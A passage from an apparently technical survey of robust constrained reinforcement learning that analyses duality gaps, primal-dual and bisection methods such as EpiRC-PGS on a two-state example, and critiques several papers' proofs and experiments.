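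Another drawback of the shared dual is that its bound need not be convex in the multipliers. With separate adversaries, each policy's Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, so the bound is convex and any local minimum a downhill search finds is also global. To see how the shared bound can fail to be convex, suppose an adversary sends the agent to room A or room B, with any probabilities, and the agent then makes a single choice. In A the agent takes either two units of reward or one unit each of reward and utility. In B it takes either three units of reward or one unit of utility. With a utility threshold of 0.5, the shared bound is 1.5 at a multiplier of 1, rises to 2 at a multiplier of 2 and falls back to 1.5 at a multiplier of 3. Dynamic programming makes the bound easy to evaluate at each multiplier, but finding the best multiplier may take a wider search.

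The same distinction between known and unknown models affects Slater's condition. Bossens and Nitanda require that for each model some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, though the policy may differ between models. With one constraint and a convex rectangular set, this guarantees that a single policy does so under every model, but with two constraints it does not always. Suppose the two-state agent must earn at least 1.85 in reward and $1/9$ in utility. For each $m$, some policy meets both requirements with almost 0.02 to spare, but no single stationary policy meets both for every $m$, because the highest reward such a policy can guarantee while meeting the utility requirement is 1.700.

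Bossens and Nitanda also write that their condition implies a zero duality gap. This holds for each model on its own, but not for the robust problem. The two-state example with its single constraint meets the condition but has a gap of 0.189 for their Lagrangian.

### Reading the reported worst cases

With separate adversaries, the reported worst-case reward and worst-case utility may never occur together. In the two-state example, the best stationary policy has a worst-case reward of 1.700 and a worst-case utility of 0.111. These add up to 1.811, but reward and utility total 2 under every model. If $m=0.75$, the policy earns 1.700 in reward and 0.300 in utility. If $m=0.25$, it earns 1.889 and 0.111. The reported pair is therefore too pessimistic as a forecast of a single outcome.

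The constraint guarantee and the reward guarantee are still sound, because each holds under every model in the set.

Results from a shared adversary need more care, because the constraint may not have been tested under its own worst model. Bossens and Nitanda's algorithm adjusts its multipliers using the constraint cost under the model it finds to be worst for the Lagrangian, and their theorem on constraint violation also concerns those models. In the two-state example, that model is $m=0.75$ whenever the multiplier is below 1. A policy that moves 16% of the time would appear to meet the threshold exactly, but at $m=0.25$ it would collect only a third of the threshold. Robustly evaluating the final policy for each utility separately would reveal the problem, and this takes little computation for rectangular sets.

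### Does the choice matter in experiments?

Bossens compared three versions of Russel and colleagues' policy-gradient algorithm that differ only in what the adversary minimises. The tests used an inventory problem and two small grid worlds with cells that incur a constraint cost, all with different dynamics from those in training. The score is the reward minus 500 times any constraint cost above the budget.

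| Test | Worst for reward | Worst for constraint | Worst for Lagrangian | Training without an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,843 | −7,812 | 32 | −3,977 |
| Grid 1, unreliable moves | −4,826 | −200 | −191 | −134 |
| Grid 1, altered moves | −4,751 | −735 | −274 | −124 |
| Grid 2, unreliable moves | −276 | −31 | −317 | −259 |
| Grid 2, hostile failures | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,451 | −1,682 |

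The Lagrangian adversary did much better than the other two on the inventory problem, but the constraint adversary did best in both tests on the second grid. Bossens's explanation is that avoiding costs on that grid was harder than reaching the goal. The reward adversary did badly on the first grid, but its average scores there are very uncertain, with standard errors of about 4,000.

These results are weak evidence about which formulation is best in principle. On the first grid, training without an adversary beat all three versions, none of which found a path to the goal, so the difficulty of training probably mattered more than the choice of worst case. A fourth version, which kept the Lagrangian adversary but started from the nominal model and gradually made the dynamics harder, also suggests this. It scored −77 instead of −191 on the first grid's unreliable-moves test, but −3,059 instead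 of 32 on the inventory problem. The tests also used selected disturbances rather than the worst model in the uncertainty set, so they did not check a worst-case guarantee.

### When each version makes sense

Separate worst cases for the reward and the constraints suit a system that must meet its constraints under every model in the set and whose owner also wants a guaranteed minimum reward. An owner who cares mainly about reward under expected conditions can use the constraint-only version, which gives the same protection against violations. Its reward figure is a forecast for one model and can be too high for others, as 1.789 was for a policy that guarantees only 1.700. Checking a constraint under the model that is worst for the reward is safe only if that model is also worst for the constraint.

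A shared adversary with a fixed multiplier is the right model if each unit of shortfall incurs a fixed charge. A delivery firm that pays a fixed fine for each late parcel, and has no other limit on lateness, cares about revenue minus fines. Both depend on the same traffic, so the firm's worst case is the traffic that minimises revenue minus fines. Separate adversaries would combine the revenue from one day with the fines from another and overstate the possible loss. If the firm's contract instead caps the expected number of late parcels under any traffic, a fixed fine no longer represents the constraint, and the firm has to check the cap under the traffic that causes the most late parcels.

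## What can robust primal-dual algorithms still guarantee?

A robust primal-dual algorithm repeats three steps. It computes the current policy's worst-case reward and utilities, changes the policy to raise the Lagrangian at the current multipliers, and then updates each multiplier by

$$\lambda_i\ \leftarrow\ \max\{0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,(b_i-\underline V_i(\pi))\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size.

Three separate things can go wrong. The dual value can exceed the value of every feasible stationary policy. The search for the best policy at a given multiplier can stop at a poor one. And most of the theory describes the average over all rounds, but the last policy can be much worse than that average.

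### The loop on the two-state example

Suppose the algorithm finds the exact best policy for each multiplier, starts with a multiplier of 0 and uses a step size of 1. Always staying is best at first, but it misses the threshold by $1/9$, so the multiplier rises by $1/9$ each round. In round 24 the multiplier is $23/9$ (about 2.56), above the optimal value of $27/11$ (about 2.45), so always moving becomes best. It exceeds the threshold by $1/9$, so the multiplier drops back to $22/9$ and always staying is best again. The two policies alternate from then on. A smaller step size delays the alternation but does not prevent it.

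| Output after 1,000 rounds | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility (threshold 0.111) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of round 999, always stay | 2.000 | 0 |
| Policy of round 1,000, always move | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| Draw one of the 1,000 policies at the start | 1.733 | 0.109 |
| Average the 1,000 action probabilities | 1.690 | 0.115 |
| Best stationary policy, for comparison | 1.700 | 0.111 |

Returning the best feasible policy of all the rounds doesn't help, because that is always moving. The mixed policy in the third row does much better, and its small violation shrinks as the rounds go on. Each update adds at least $\eta$ times the shortfall to the multiplier, so after $T$ rounds that start from a multiplier of 0,

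$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(b-\underline V_1(\pi_t)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta\,T}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average shortfall over the rounds goes to zero. Many constraint guarantees for primal-dual methods rely on this result. It limits only the average, so every second policy can still miss the threshold by a wide margin.

The fourth row shows the single stationary policy obtained by averaging the probabilities of moving, which has $x=0.489$. It is feasible and close to optimal, but only because of the direction in which the curves bend. If staying earned the utility and moving earned the reward, with a threshold of $19/11 \approx 1.727$, the loop would again settle into using each policy half the time, but the averaged policy would have a utility of only 1.684 and violate the constraint.

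Kitamura and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 as an objection to methods that mix policies, including the one in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*. They are right that averaging policies' action probabilities does not average their returns. But that paper defines its mixed policy as drawing one policy at the start of the episode, which does average the returns, so the objection does not invalidate its duality argument.

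Their experiments show that the difference matters in practice. They ran a Lagrangian loop on small random problems with five constraints and ten random seeds. The latest policy did not become feasible in a problem with a KL uncertainty set, and the policy from averaged action probabilities did not become feasible in a problem with five candidate models. In an ordinary CMDP, averaging the occupancy measures gave a near-optimal policy, but averaging the action probabilities did not.

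### A policy search that can get stuck

The algorithm in the run above could find the best policy for each multiplier. Most algorithms instead use gradient steps, which improve the policy a little at a time. In an ordinary MDP that can start in any state, a policy that no small change improves is globally optimal. But a Lagrangian with separate worst cases can have local optima that are not global. With a multiplier of 2.9 in the two-state example, always staying scores 1.678 and always moving scores 1.777. Moving occasionally scores less than always staying, so a learner that starts with always staying never leaves that policy.

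At the optimal multiplier of $27/11$ the two policies tie, so neither is a bad local optimum. Kitamura and colleagues proved that some other problems have a bad local optimum even at the optimal multiplier. By their gradient-conflict theorem, for every discount factor $\gamma$ there is an RCMDP with only two models, and a multiplier, for which some policy scores better on the Lagrangian than all its neighbours but at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$ worse than the best policy. With $\gamma=0.9$ this gap is 1.69, in a problem where each total lies between 0 and 10. For a suitable threshold, that multiplier also solves the dual problem.

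The paper's construction uses costs, but it is easier to follow with rewards. In state A, one action earns a unit of reward and the other earns a unit of utility. State B earns nothing. Every step leads to B, except that under the first model the reward action takes the agent from B back to A. Two further states, which the agent cannot influence, make the first model the worst for reward and the second the worst for utility. The multiplier is 1.

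Consider the policy that always chooses the utility action.

- Switching to the reward action only in A trades a unit of utility for a unit of reward, which leaves the Lagrangian unchanged.
- Switching only in B takes the agent back to A under the first model, but it still earns no reward there.
- Switching in both states lets the agent return to A every second step and collect a reward each time. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that starts in A gains 5.26 in reward and gives up 1 in utility.

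The improvement needs both changes at once. If the agent makes each change with a small probability, the gain is proportional to the product of the two probabilities, so it does not contribute to the gradient. A small bonus for the utility action then makes this flat point a strict local optimum. The proof sets the bonus to $\gamma/4$, which gives a loss of only $\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. A bonus of $\gamma/12$ gives the stated figure. The erratum to the paper withdraws the guarantee for its algorithm but does not change this theorem.

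The theorem has two limits. Its uncertainty set is not rectangular, because the adversary must choose one of two complete models. It also doesn't establish that the duality gap in its example is zero, although Kitamura and colleagues present gradient conflict as a difficulty that remains when strong duality holds. A simpler case confirms that the difficulty can remain. In 2026, Kitamura and colleagues found an unconstrained robust MDP with two models in which gradient steps can get stuck at a policy with a cost of 0.505, when another policy has a cost of 0.1. Adding a constraint that every policy meets makes the optimal multiplier and the duality gap zero but doesn't remove the bad local optimum.

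### Gradient steps with worst-case values

Russel and colleagues use a heuristic that puts worst-case values into the ordinary policy-gradient formula. Wang and colleagues object that this ignores how the worst-case model changes with the policy.

If a single model is worst for the current policy, the gradient of the robust value equals the gradient of the return under that model, so the shift in the worst model as the policy changes can be ignored. But the whole gradient has to be computed under that model, including how often the policy visits each state. An update that combines worst-case values with visit frequencies from the nominal model gives decisions the wrong weights.

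In the two-state example, this error would make the multiplier balance at 2.7 instead of 2.43, but the policy would still be $x=8/17$ because the threshold alone determines it. With several decisions to make, the wrong weights can favour a different policy, and no theorem guarantees how good that policy is.

Wang and colleagues' robust primal-dual algorithm uses the correct gradient and adds a damping term to the multiplier's update. For one constraint it reads

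$$\lambda_{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,\Lambda]}\Big(\lambda_t+\eta_t\big(b-\underline V_1(\pi_t)\big)-\eta_t\nu_t\lambda_t\Big),$$

where "clip" keeps the multiplier between 0 and a cap $\Lambda$, and the damping weight $\nu_t$ shrinks over time. A gradient step on the policy follows. Their theorem says that within about $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds some round comes within $2\epsilon$ of a stationary point, where neither the policy nor the multiplier has a first-order reason to change. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes about sixteen times as many rounds. The theorem concerns the best round, while the printed algorithm returns the policy of the last one. It does not say that a stationary point is optimal.

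In the two-state example, however, the cap that Wang and colleagues derive from Slater's condition is 36. With that cap, the only stationary point is the constrained optimum, $x=8/17$, with a multiplier of 2.43. So the theorem implies that the algorithm comes close to this policy in some round, although exact maximisation of the Lagrangian would never select it.

Damping makes this possible, whereas plain gradient steps drift away from $8/17$. With damping, a multiplier that adjusts much faster than the policy stays close to the shortfall divided by $\nu$, so the algorithm in effect penalizes violations quadratically. With $\nu=0.01$, the algorithm settles near the optimum if the policy's step size is below about 4% of the multiplier's. The resulting policy falls short of the threshold by about 0.025. A smaller $\nu$ reduces this shortfall but requires even smaller policy steps.

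Wang and colleagues also write that their algorithm always returns a robustly feasible policy, but their proposition only limits the violation to $2\epsilon$, and only if the multiplier's update lands below the cap. They suggest choosing a cap above the optimal multiplier, which isn't always enough. In the two-state example, a cap of 2.5 is above the optimal multiplier of $27/11$, but the policy of always staying, paired with a multiplier of 2.5, is then a stationary point. Small steps cannot improve the policy, the multiplier cannot rise, and the agent never collects any utility.

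The theorem also requires gradients that change smoothly, and many robust values don't have them. Under a contamination set with share $\delta$, the gradient can jump when a different state becomes the one with the lowest value. Wang and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth approximation:

$$\min_s v(s)\ \approx\ \frac1\sigma\log\sum_s e^{\sigma v(s)},\qquad \sigma<0.$$

The approximation is never above the true minimum and at most $\log|S|/|\sigma|$ below it, so a policy that meets its threshold with smoothed values also meets it with the true values. The error in a policy's value is at most $\gamma\delta\log|S|/(|\sigma|(1-\gamma))$. With 64 states, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.2$ and $\sigma=-100$, this bound is 0.075.

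For contamination sets, the algorithm can also learn from samples of the nominal model alone, because the worst case depends only on the nominal transitions and the lowest state value. Wang and colleagues require an evaluation error of order $\epsilon^2$ in each round, and their evaluation method needs samples in proportion to the inverse square of its error. The algorithm therefore needs about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples per round and $\epsilon^{-8}$ in total, which is a lot even for moderate accuracy.

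The tests of the algorithm used randomly generated MDPs, a frozen-lake grid and a taxi grid, with contamination of 20% and 30%. The algorithm and a version with the heuristic update both met the constraint in the worst case, while a non-robust primal-dual method did not. The algorithm, which uses the correct gradient, achieved a higher worst-case reward than the heuristic version. The utilities in these tests were mostly random numbers, so the results are evidence that the algorithm works as an optimiser but provide little evidence about how it would perform on safety tasks.

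### A game against the multiplier

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* goes back to exact maximisation and accepts a mixed policy as the answer. One player chooses the best policy for the current multipliers. The other updates the multipliers with a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Let $\hat\pi$ be the equal mixture of the first $T$ policies, $\hat\lambda$ the average multiplier and $R_T$ the total regret. Then

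$$d^\star\ \le\ \max_\pi L(\pi,\hat\lambda)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L(\pi_t,\lambda_t)\ \le\ \min_{\lambda}L(\hat\pi,\lambda)+\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

The second inequality holds because each $\pi_t$ is the best response to $\lambda_t$, and the third follows from the definition of regret. With one constraint and a multiplier between 0 and $\Lambda$, the mixture earns at least $d^\star-R_T/T$. It misses the threshold by at most $R_T/(T(\Lambda-\lambda^\star))$, where $\lambda^\star$ is the optimal multiplier. Both errors vanish as $T$ grows. The algorithm stops when the second and fourth quantities, without the regret term, are close enough.

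This guarantee covers the original reward and constraint as well as the Lagrangian. The duality gap does not affect it because there is no gap over mixed policies, but it holds only if the algorithm finds an exact best response every round.

The paper shows how to compute that best response for one class of problems. The uncertainty set is a contamination set with share $\beta$, and the process has a fail state that the agent never leaves and that yields no reward or utility. Rewards and utilities are never negative, so the fail state is the worst state for the reward and for every utility. The adversary therefore sends a share $\beta$ of transitions there under every policy, and each robust value equals an ordinary value with the discount factor reduced from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\beta)$. Standard dynamic programming then finds the best response.

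The result is correct, but the problem is a CMDP with a shorter horizon. As in the warehouse example, one model is worst for everything, so there is no duality gap even for stationary policies, and a linear program would solve the problem directly.

For general uncertainty sets, the paper proves that no greedy operator can both shrink errors by a factor $\gamma$ and converge to the correct Lagrangian value for every policy. Such an operator keeps one number per state, here the reward's value plus $\lambda$ times the utility's, and ranks actions by these numbers. The printed theorem subtracts the utility where it should add it, but the earlier total variation example proves the same result with the correct sign.

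In that example, both next states had a combined value of 10 in each of two cases, but the separate worst-case values added up to 8 in one case and 10 in the other. If two policies produce these two cases, the correct values of the preceding state are $8\gamma$ and $10\gamma$. The two lists of correct values differ only at that state, by $2\gamma$. An update that uses only these lists must return $8\gamma$ for one and $10\gamma$ for the other, so it does not shrink the difference.

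The theorem rules out methods that store a single combined value per state, but not gradient methods or methods that track reward and utility separately. Both of these alternatives have to deal with the local optima described above.

The experiment used a simulated racing car that earns reward for covering track, with constraints on slow driving and on driving near the edge. The baseline had a discount factor of 0.95, and two robust versions used 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to contamination of about 2.6% and 5.3%. Each ran for 25 rounds, and the resulting mixed policies were tested on cars with altered engine power, inertia, brakes or steering. The robust versions met the constraints under more of these changes, and under some steering changes they also earned more reward. The evidence is modest because it comes from one task and three random seeds, with no comparison to any other robust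 method. It suggests that planning over a shorter horizon can help against changes that are very different from a sudden jump to a fail state.

### Mirror descent on the policy and the model

Bossens and Nitanda's algorithm also trains the adversary. It improves the policy by mirror descent, which usually multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value and then rescales the probabilities. This keeps each new policy close to the last one. A similar update moves the transition model towards the worst case while keeping it inside the uncertainty set. Both updates use the Lagrangian with a shared adversary. The algorithm also uses an augmented multiplier, which adds the current constraint violation to the accumulated one so that the policy adjusts sooner.

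With exact values and gradients, the stated error is of order $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. Adding a bonus for random policies makes the stated error fall exponentially, but that error is measured against the optimum of the altered problem. When values and gradients are estimated from samples, the stated error is of order $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is now the number of samples.

The proof establishes the $1/T$ bound for the Lagrangian at the current round's multipliers, although the paper states it for the original objective, which gives infeasible policies a value of minus infinity. In the two-state example with a multiplier of 1, every policy has zero Lagrangian error, including always staying.

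The printed proof doesn't establish the rate for the Lagrangian either. It uses the fact that any policy is the endpoint of some $k$-step run of gradient descent on a fixed model, and then applies a known bound for such runs. This step doesn't depend on how the algorithm reached the policy. If the bound's constant were the same for all runs, every policy would be within a constant over $k$ of the optimum for every $k$, and therefore optimal. The known bound doesn't imply this because its constant depends on the run's starting point, which here changes with $k$. The exponential rate relies on the same step.

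The sample-complexity theorem has a different proof and does bound reward loss and constraint violation separately. With about $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, the average loss of reward and the average constraint violation are both of order $\epsilon$. The constraint bound uses the inequality from the start of this section, so it again concerns an average over rounds and covers only the models that the shared adversary chose.

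The theorem also requires a very small uncertainty set. With $\gamma=0.9$, two actions and one constraint, the next-state probabilities can change by a total of about 0.0001, up to a constant factor that the paper does not specify.

The experiments used a neural-network version of the method, which departs from the theory in several ways. One task was to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart slow, and the others were inventory problems. Bossens and Nitanda compared their method with other algorithms, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Their main score is the return minus a fixed multiple of any constraint violation. The table includes only methods that use multipliers and gives each method's average score over the test environments, with its lowest score in brackets.

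| Method | Cart, 20,000 steps | Cart, 200,000 steps | Inventory, 16,000 steps | Inventory, 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, no adversary | 35.5 (8.6) | 36.1 (−17.8) | −942 (−1,107) | −838 (−939) |
| Same, augmented multiplier | 35.0 (13.8) | 35.0 (−28.3) | −1,369 (−1,594) | −838 (−939) |
| Mirror descent with adversary | 34.3 (25.3) | 37.3 (12.3) | −1,083 (−1,338) | −933 (−1,118) |
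| Same, augmented multiplier | 33.8 (24.0) | 36.5 (13.1) | −838 (−940) | −838 (−940) |
| PPO, no adversary | −23.6 (−229) | 32.0 (−58.2) | −1,597 (−1,879) | −838 (−939) |
| PPO with adversary | −39.4 (−388) | 32.1 (−35.6) | −1,660 (−2,190) | −932 (−1,118) |

On the cart, training against an adversary hardly changed the average score of mirror descent but clearly raised its lowest score. On the single-product inventory problem, the method with both an adversary and an augmented multiplier learned fastest, but after long training it only matched the methods without an adversary. The method with an adversary but no augmentation did worse than those methods, although the text calls it the top performer. No method came close to meeting the inventory constraint. The tests covered only some of the environments in the uncertainty set, so the true worst case may be worse than the lowest scores.

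## Can bisection on the reward level replace the Lagrangian?

In the two-state example, the Lagrangian bound is 1.727, although no feasible stationary policy earns more than 1.700. Bisection avoids this gap by searching over reward levels instead of using multipliers. Each step tests the midpoint $y$ of the remaining range by checking whether some policy earns at least $y$ in the worst case while meeting every constraint. If one does, the search moves to higher levels, and if not, to lower ones. This finds the optimum whether or not strong duality holds, but it requires a reliable check at each level, and no efficient one is known for RCMDPs in general.

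### The epigraph form

For a given level $y$, let a policy's margin be its smallest surplus, counting the reward as one more constraint with threshold $y$:

$$M_y(\pi)=\min\big\{\underline V_0(\pi)-y,\ \underline V_1(\pi)-b_1,\ \dots,\ \underline V_m(\pi)-b_m\big\},\qquad M^\star(y)=\max_\pi M_y(\pi).$$

The margin is non-negative exactly when the policy earns at least $y$ and meets every threshold. The epigraph form looks for the highest level at which some policy manages this:

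$$\max\{\,y:\ M^\star(y)\ge 0\,\}.$$

Kitamura and colleagues brought this form to RCMDPs in 2024, using costs instead of rewards. With costs, the permitted levels for each policy are those at or above its cost. Together, the policies and their permitted levels form the epigraph of the cost function, which is the set of points on or above its graph.

If some policy is feasible, the epigraph form has the same optimum $p^\star$ as the original problem. For any level $y\le p^\star$, the optimal policy is feasible and earns $p^\star$, so its margin is non-negative and the level passes. Conversely, if a level $y$ passes, the policy with the largest margin is feasible and earns at least $y$, so $y\le p^\star$. The levels that pass are therefore exactly those up to $p^\star$. At $p^\star$, any policy with the largest margin is feasible and earns $p^\star$, so the epigraph form also gives an optimal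 policy.

This proof requires only that optimal policies exist, which they do because robust values change continuously with the policy. It does not average two policies or swap a minimum with a maximum, and it does not assume convexity, Slater's condition or a rectangular uncertainty set.

On the curve of worst-case reward against worst-case utility, a Lagrangian bound corresponds to a straight line, which cannot touch the curve where it sags. Bisection instead checks whether some point on the curve meets or exceeds both a reward level and the utility threshold. The level and threshold form a corner, which can touch the curve even where it sags.

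### Bisection on the two-state example

Total reward lies between 0 and 2, so the search starts with that range. Moving more often raises utility and lowers reward, so the margin is largest where the two surpluses are equal. The exception is level 1, where the reward surplus is larger even if the policy always moves.

| Level tested | Best probability of moving | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility | Margin | Result |
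|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 0.111 | passes |
| 1.5 | 0.751 | 1.561 | 0.172 | 0.061 | passes |
| 1.75 | 0.406 | 1.736 | 0.097 | −0.014 | fails |
| 1.625 | 0.571 | 1.647 | 0.133 | 0.022 | passes |
| 1.6875 | 0.487 | 1.691 | 0.115 | 0.004 | passes |
| 1.71875 | 0.446 | 1.713 | 0.106 | −0.005 | fails |

After six tests the optimum lies between 1.6875 and 1.71875, and four more tests would narrow this range to a width of 0.002. A reward level of 1.727, the Lagrangian bound, would fail the test with a best margin of −0.008. The search returns the policy from the highest level that passed. After six tests this policy moves with probability 0.487, meets the threshold and earns 1.691. With more tests the level approaches 1.7 and the policy approaches $x=8/17$, which no multiplier could single out.

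Near the optimum, the margin is less than a third the size of the error in the level. Gaining one unit of utility there means giving up about 2.43 units of reward, so the best policy splits any shortfall between the two. A level that is too high by 0.01 therefore has a margin of only $-0.01/3.43$, about −0.003, and the test has to detect a shortfall that small. Measuring utility on a different scale changes how precise an approximate test has to be, although it never changes whether a level passes an exact test.

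### How EpiRC-PGS tests a level

In the two-state example, there is only one number to choose. With many states, finding the policy with the largest margin is itself a hard problem. Dynamic programming does not solve it, even for rectangular uncertainty sets, because the adversary chooses both the model and the total used to judge the policy. The choice of total holds for the whole run, so it links the states.

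Kitamura and colleagues used gradient steps instead. Their algorithm, EpiRC-PGS (Epigraph Robust Constrained Policy Gradient Search), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. An outer loop does the bisection. For each level, an inner loop computes the worst-case reward and utilities of the current policy, picks the one with the smallest surplus, and takes a step that raises it:

$$\pi\ \leftarrow\ \operatorname{Proj}_\Pi\big(\pi+\alpha\,\nabla V_i(\pi,P_i)\big).$$

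Here $i$ is the total with the smallest surplus, $P_i$ is its worst model, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\operatorname{Proj}_\Pi$ turns the result back into valid action probabilities. The inner loop returns the policy with the largest margin among those it visited, so the algorithm doesn't have to store or mix old policies. The uncertainty set doesn't have to be rectangular, as long as some method can compute worst-case values and gradients, which is possible for a short list of candidate models.

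EpiRC-PGS follows the gradient of one total at a time, which was meant to prevent the gradient conflict that traps Lagrangian methods. In the earlier example with states A and B, those methods get stuck at the policy that always chooses the utility action. If the level is above this policy's reward and the threshold is below its utility, the reward has the smallest surplus, so EpiRC-PGS follows only the reward gradient. It starts choosing the reward action in A, after which the change in B helps too.

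The original paper claimed that if the process can start in any state, the inner loop can stop only at a policy with the largest possible margin. From this it derived that the method finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy after about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ robust evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. The hidden constant was enormous because the number of inner steps grew with the fourteenth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10^{14}$ for $\gamma=0.9$.

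The binary search accounts for little of the method's high sample complexity, although *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) attributes it to the search. With $\gamma=0.9$, testing eight reward levels shrinks the search range from 10 to 0.04. The factor $\varepsilon^{-4}$ comes from the inner loop.

### The experiments

Kitamura and colleagues ran EpiRC-PGS on the random problems where their Lagrangian loop sometimes failed to reach a feasible policy. The problems had five to seven states and three or four actions. The inner loop took 1,000 steps per level for the KL uncertainty set and 10,000 for the other two settings. EpiRC-PGS quickly found a feasible policy with a low cost in all three settings.

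EpiRC-PGS came close to the optimum in the CMDP, the only setting with a known optimum, which came from a linear program. In the two robust settings, it was compared with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. Those results show that the algorithm found feasible policies that did better than the random one, but they don't show how far these were from optimal. The KL experiment also penalized the adversary at a fixed rate for departing from the nominal model instead of giving it a fixed radius, so the effective size of the uncertainty set varied with the policy and with the total being evaluated.

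In tests by Ganguly and colleagues, EpiRC-PGS found no feasible policy on a six-state river-swimming problem, but their own method found one. They gave EpiRC-PGS only 100 inner steps per level in their timing runs, so it may have failed because of a short inner loop rather than a trap.

### The erratum

According to a 2026 erratum to the EpiRC-PGS paper, the proof that the inner loop stops only at an optimal policy is wrong, so the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ guarantee is no longer proven.

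The proof's error concerns ties between surpluses. Raising the smallest surplus eventually makes it equal to another, so the inner loop tends to end at a tie. Once two surpluses are tied, the steps alternate between their gradients, and progress stops when some weighted average of the two gradients leaves no room for improvement. The first half of the proof correctly shows that a policy has the largest margin if one of the tied gradients, taken alone, leaves no room for improvement. The second half wrongly claims that considering each tied gradient alone is equivalent to considering all their weighted averages.

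Kitamura and colleagues refuted that claim in 2026 with a one-line example. Write $g$ for the gradient and $z$ for the change in the policy:

$$\min_{g\in\{-1,1\}}\ \max_{z\in[-1,1]} g z = 1,\qquad\text{but}\qquad \min_{g\in[-1,1]}\ \max_{z\in[-1,1]} g z = 0.$$

On the left, $g$ must be one of the two original gradients, and either one allows an improvement of 1. On the right, $g$ may also be their average, which is 0 and allows no improvement. The proof is wrong because it covers only the change $z=0$. There, all gradients give the same value, so an original gradient seems to do as well as the average. But for $z=1$, $g=1$ gives 1 and the average gives 0.

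The claimed equality fails even at the optimum of the two-state example. At level 1.7 and $x=8/17$, both surpluses are zero. Raising $x$ lowers the reward at a rate of 0.54 and raises the utility at a rate of 0.22, so neither gradient is zero. Their weighted average is zero when the reward gradient has weight 29% and the utility gradient 71%. The ratio of the utility weight to the reward weight is 2.43, which is also the multiplier that balanced the Lagrangian at this point. EpiRC-PGS therefore still adds up conflicting gradients, with weights that depend on how often each surplus is the smallest.

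This does no harm in the two-state example, because the margin rises up to the balance point and falls after it. Steps on the margin return to this point, while plain gradient steps on the Lagrangian drift away from it. With more decisions to make, tied gradients can also cancel at a bad policy. A better proof cannot establish the general claim, because Kitamura and colleagues also found a case in which the descent gets trapped and proved that the problem itself can be NP-hard.

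The withdrawn proof was meant to correct one in a 2023 paper on unconstrained robust MDPs by Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik. The earlier proof bounds a nonnegative quantity by a nonpositive one.

The inner loop keeps its guarantee if the transition model is known. Kitamura and colleagues proved that, in this case, a policy is globally optimal if no small change improves it to first order, again assuming that the process can start in any state. About $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps are then enough. EpiRC-PGS is therefore still sound for CMDPs, which is consistent with its good result in the one experiment with a known optimum.

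### When the test at a level is wrong

The erratum doesn't affect the epigraph form or bisection with an exact test. For an approximate test, suppose the inner solver finds a policy whose margin is within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the largest, and the evaluation of each total is accurate to within $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$. A separate theorem by Kitamura and colleagues states that the policy after $K$ tests is then $\varepsilon$-optimal with

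$$\varepsilon=2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})+\frac{2^{-K}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof doesn't use the withdrawn step, but it has a separate error. It takes the optimal policy's margin at a level $y$ to be $p^\star-y$. For levels below $p^\star$, this ignores the constraints. The optimal policy usually has no surplus on them, which makes its margin zero.

The two-state example contradicts the stated bound. Suppose evaluation is exact and the solver is accurate to within 0.004. At level 1.6875 the largest margin is 0.0037, so the solver may return a policy with a slightly negative margin, in which case the search rejects a level that should pass. The search then converges to 1.6875 from below and may return a policy that earns only 1.687. The loss is 0.013, but the theorem's bound is 0.008 after many tests. The loss can be larger when gaining a unit of utility requires giving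 up more reward.

A more lenient test repairs the theorem. It accepts a level whenever the estimated margin is at least $-(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})$, and the algorithm keeps the policy that passed. No level up to $p^\star$ can then fail, so the final level is at most $2^{-K}/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum. The policy misses that level and the constraint thresholds by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$, which is within the stated bound.

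Occasional large errors are more dangerous, because bisection never returns to a range it has discarded. If it wrongly rejects level 1 in the two-state example, it then searches only below 1 and returns the policy of always moving, which is feasible but earns 14% less than the optimum. If it wrongly accepts level 1.75, it then searches only above 1.75, where every level fails, and returns the policy it found for 1.75. That policy misses the utility threshold by 13%.

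With exact evaluation, only the first kind of error can happen, where an achievable level is rejected. A level passes only if the solver has found a feasible policy that guarantees it, whereas a rejection may just mean that the solver got stuck. EpiRC-PGS can therefore return a policy with a verified worst-case reward and verified constraints, but it cannot certify that no better policy exists. An upper bound on the optimal reward has to come from elsewhere, for example from the exact maximum of a Lagrangian.

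Evaluation from samples can produce both kinds of error, but binary search can tolerate some noise because the lenient test allows for small errors and repetition reduces random ones. Ganguly and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that binary search works only if the estimates are perfect, and *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* goes too far in saying that it fails under noise. If each of ten tests has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 40%. Running each test five times and taking the majority result cuts this to about 1%. Repetition doesn't help if the solver gets stuck at the same bad policy every time. It also helps little at levels so close to the optimum that the noise exceeds the margin, although an error there usually loses little reward.

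### Could a single loop do the same?

Solving a fresh policy problem at every level is slow. Kitamura and colleagues considered merging the two loops by putting a multiplier on the margin and adjusting the level, the policy and the multiplier together. This would work like a primal-dual method for the problem

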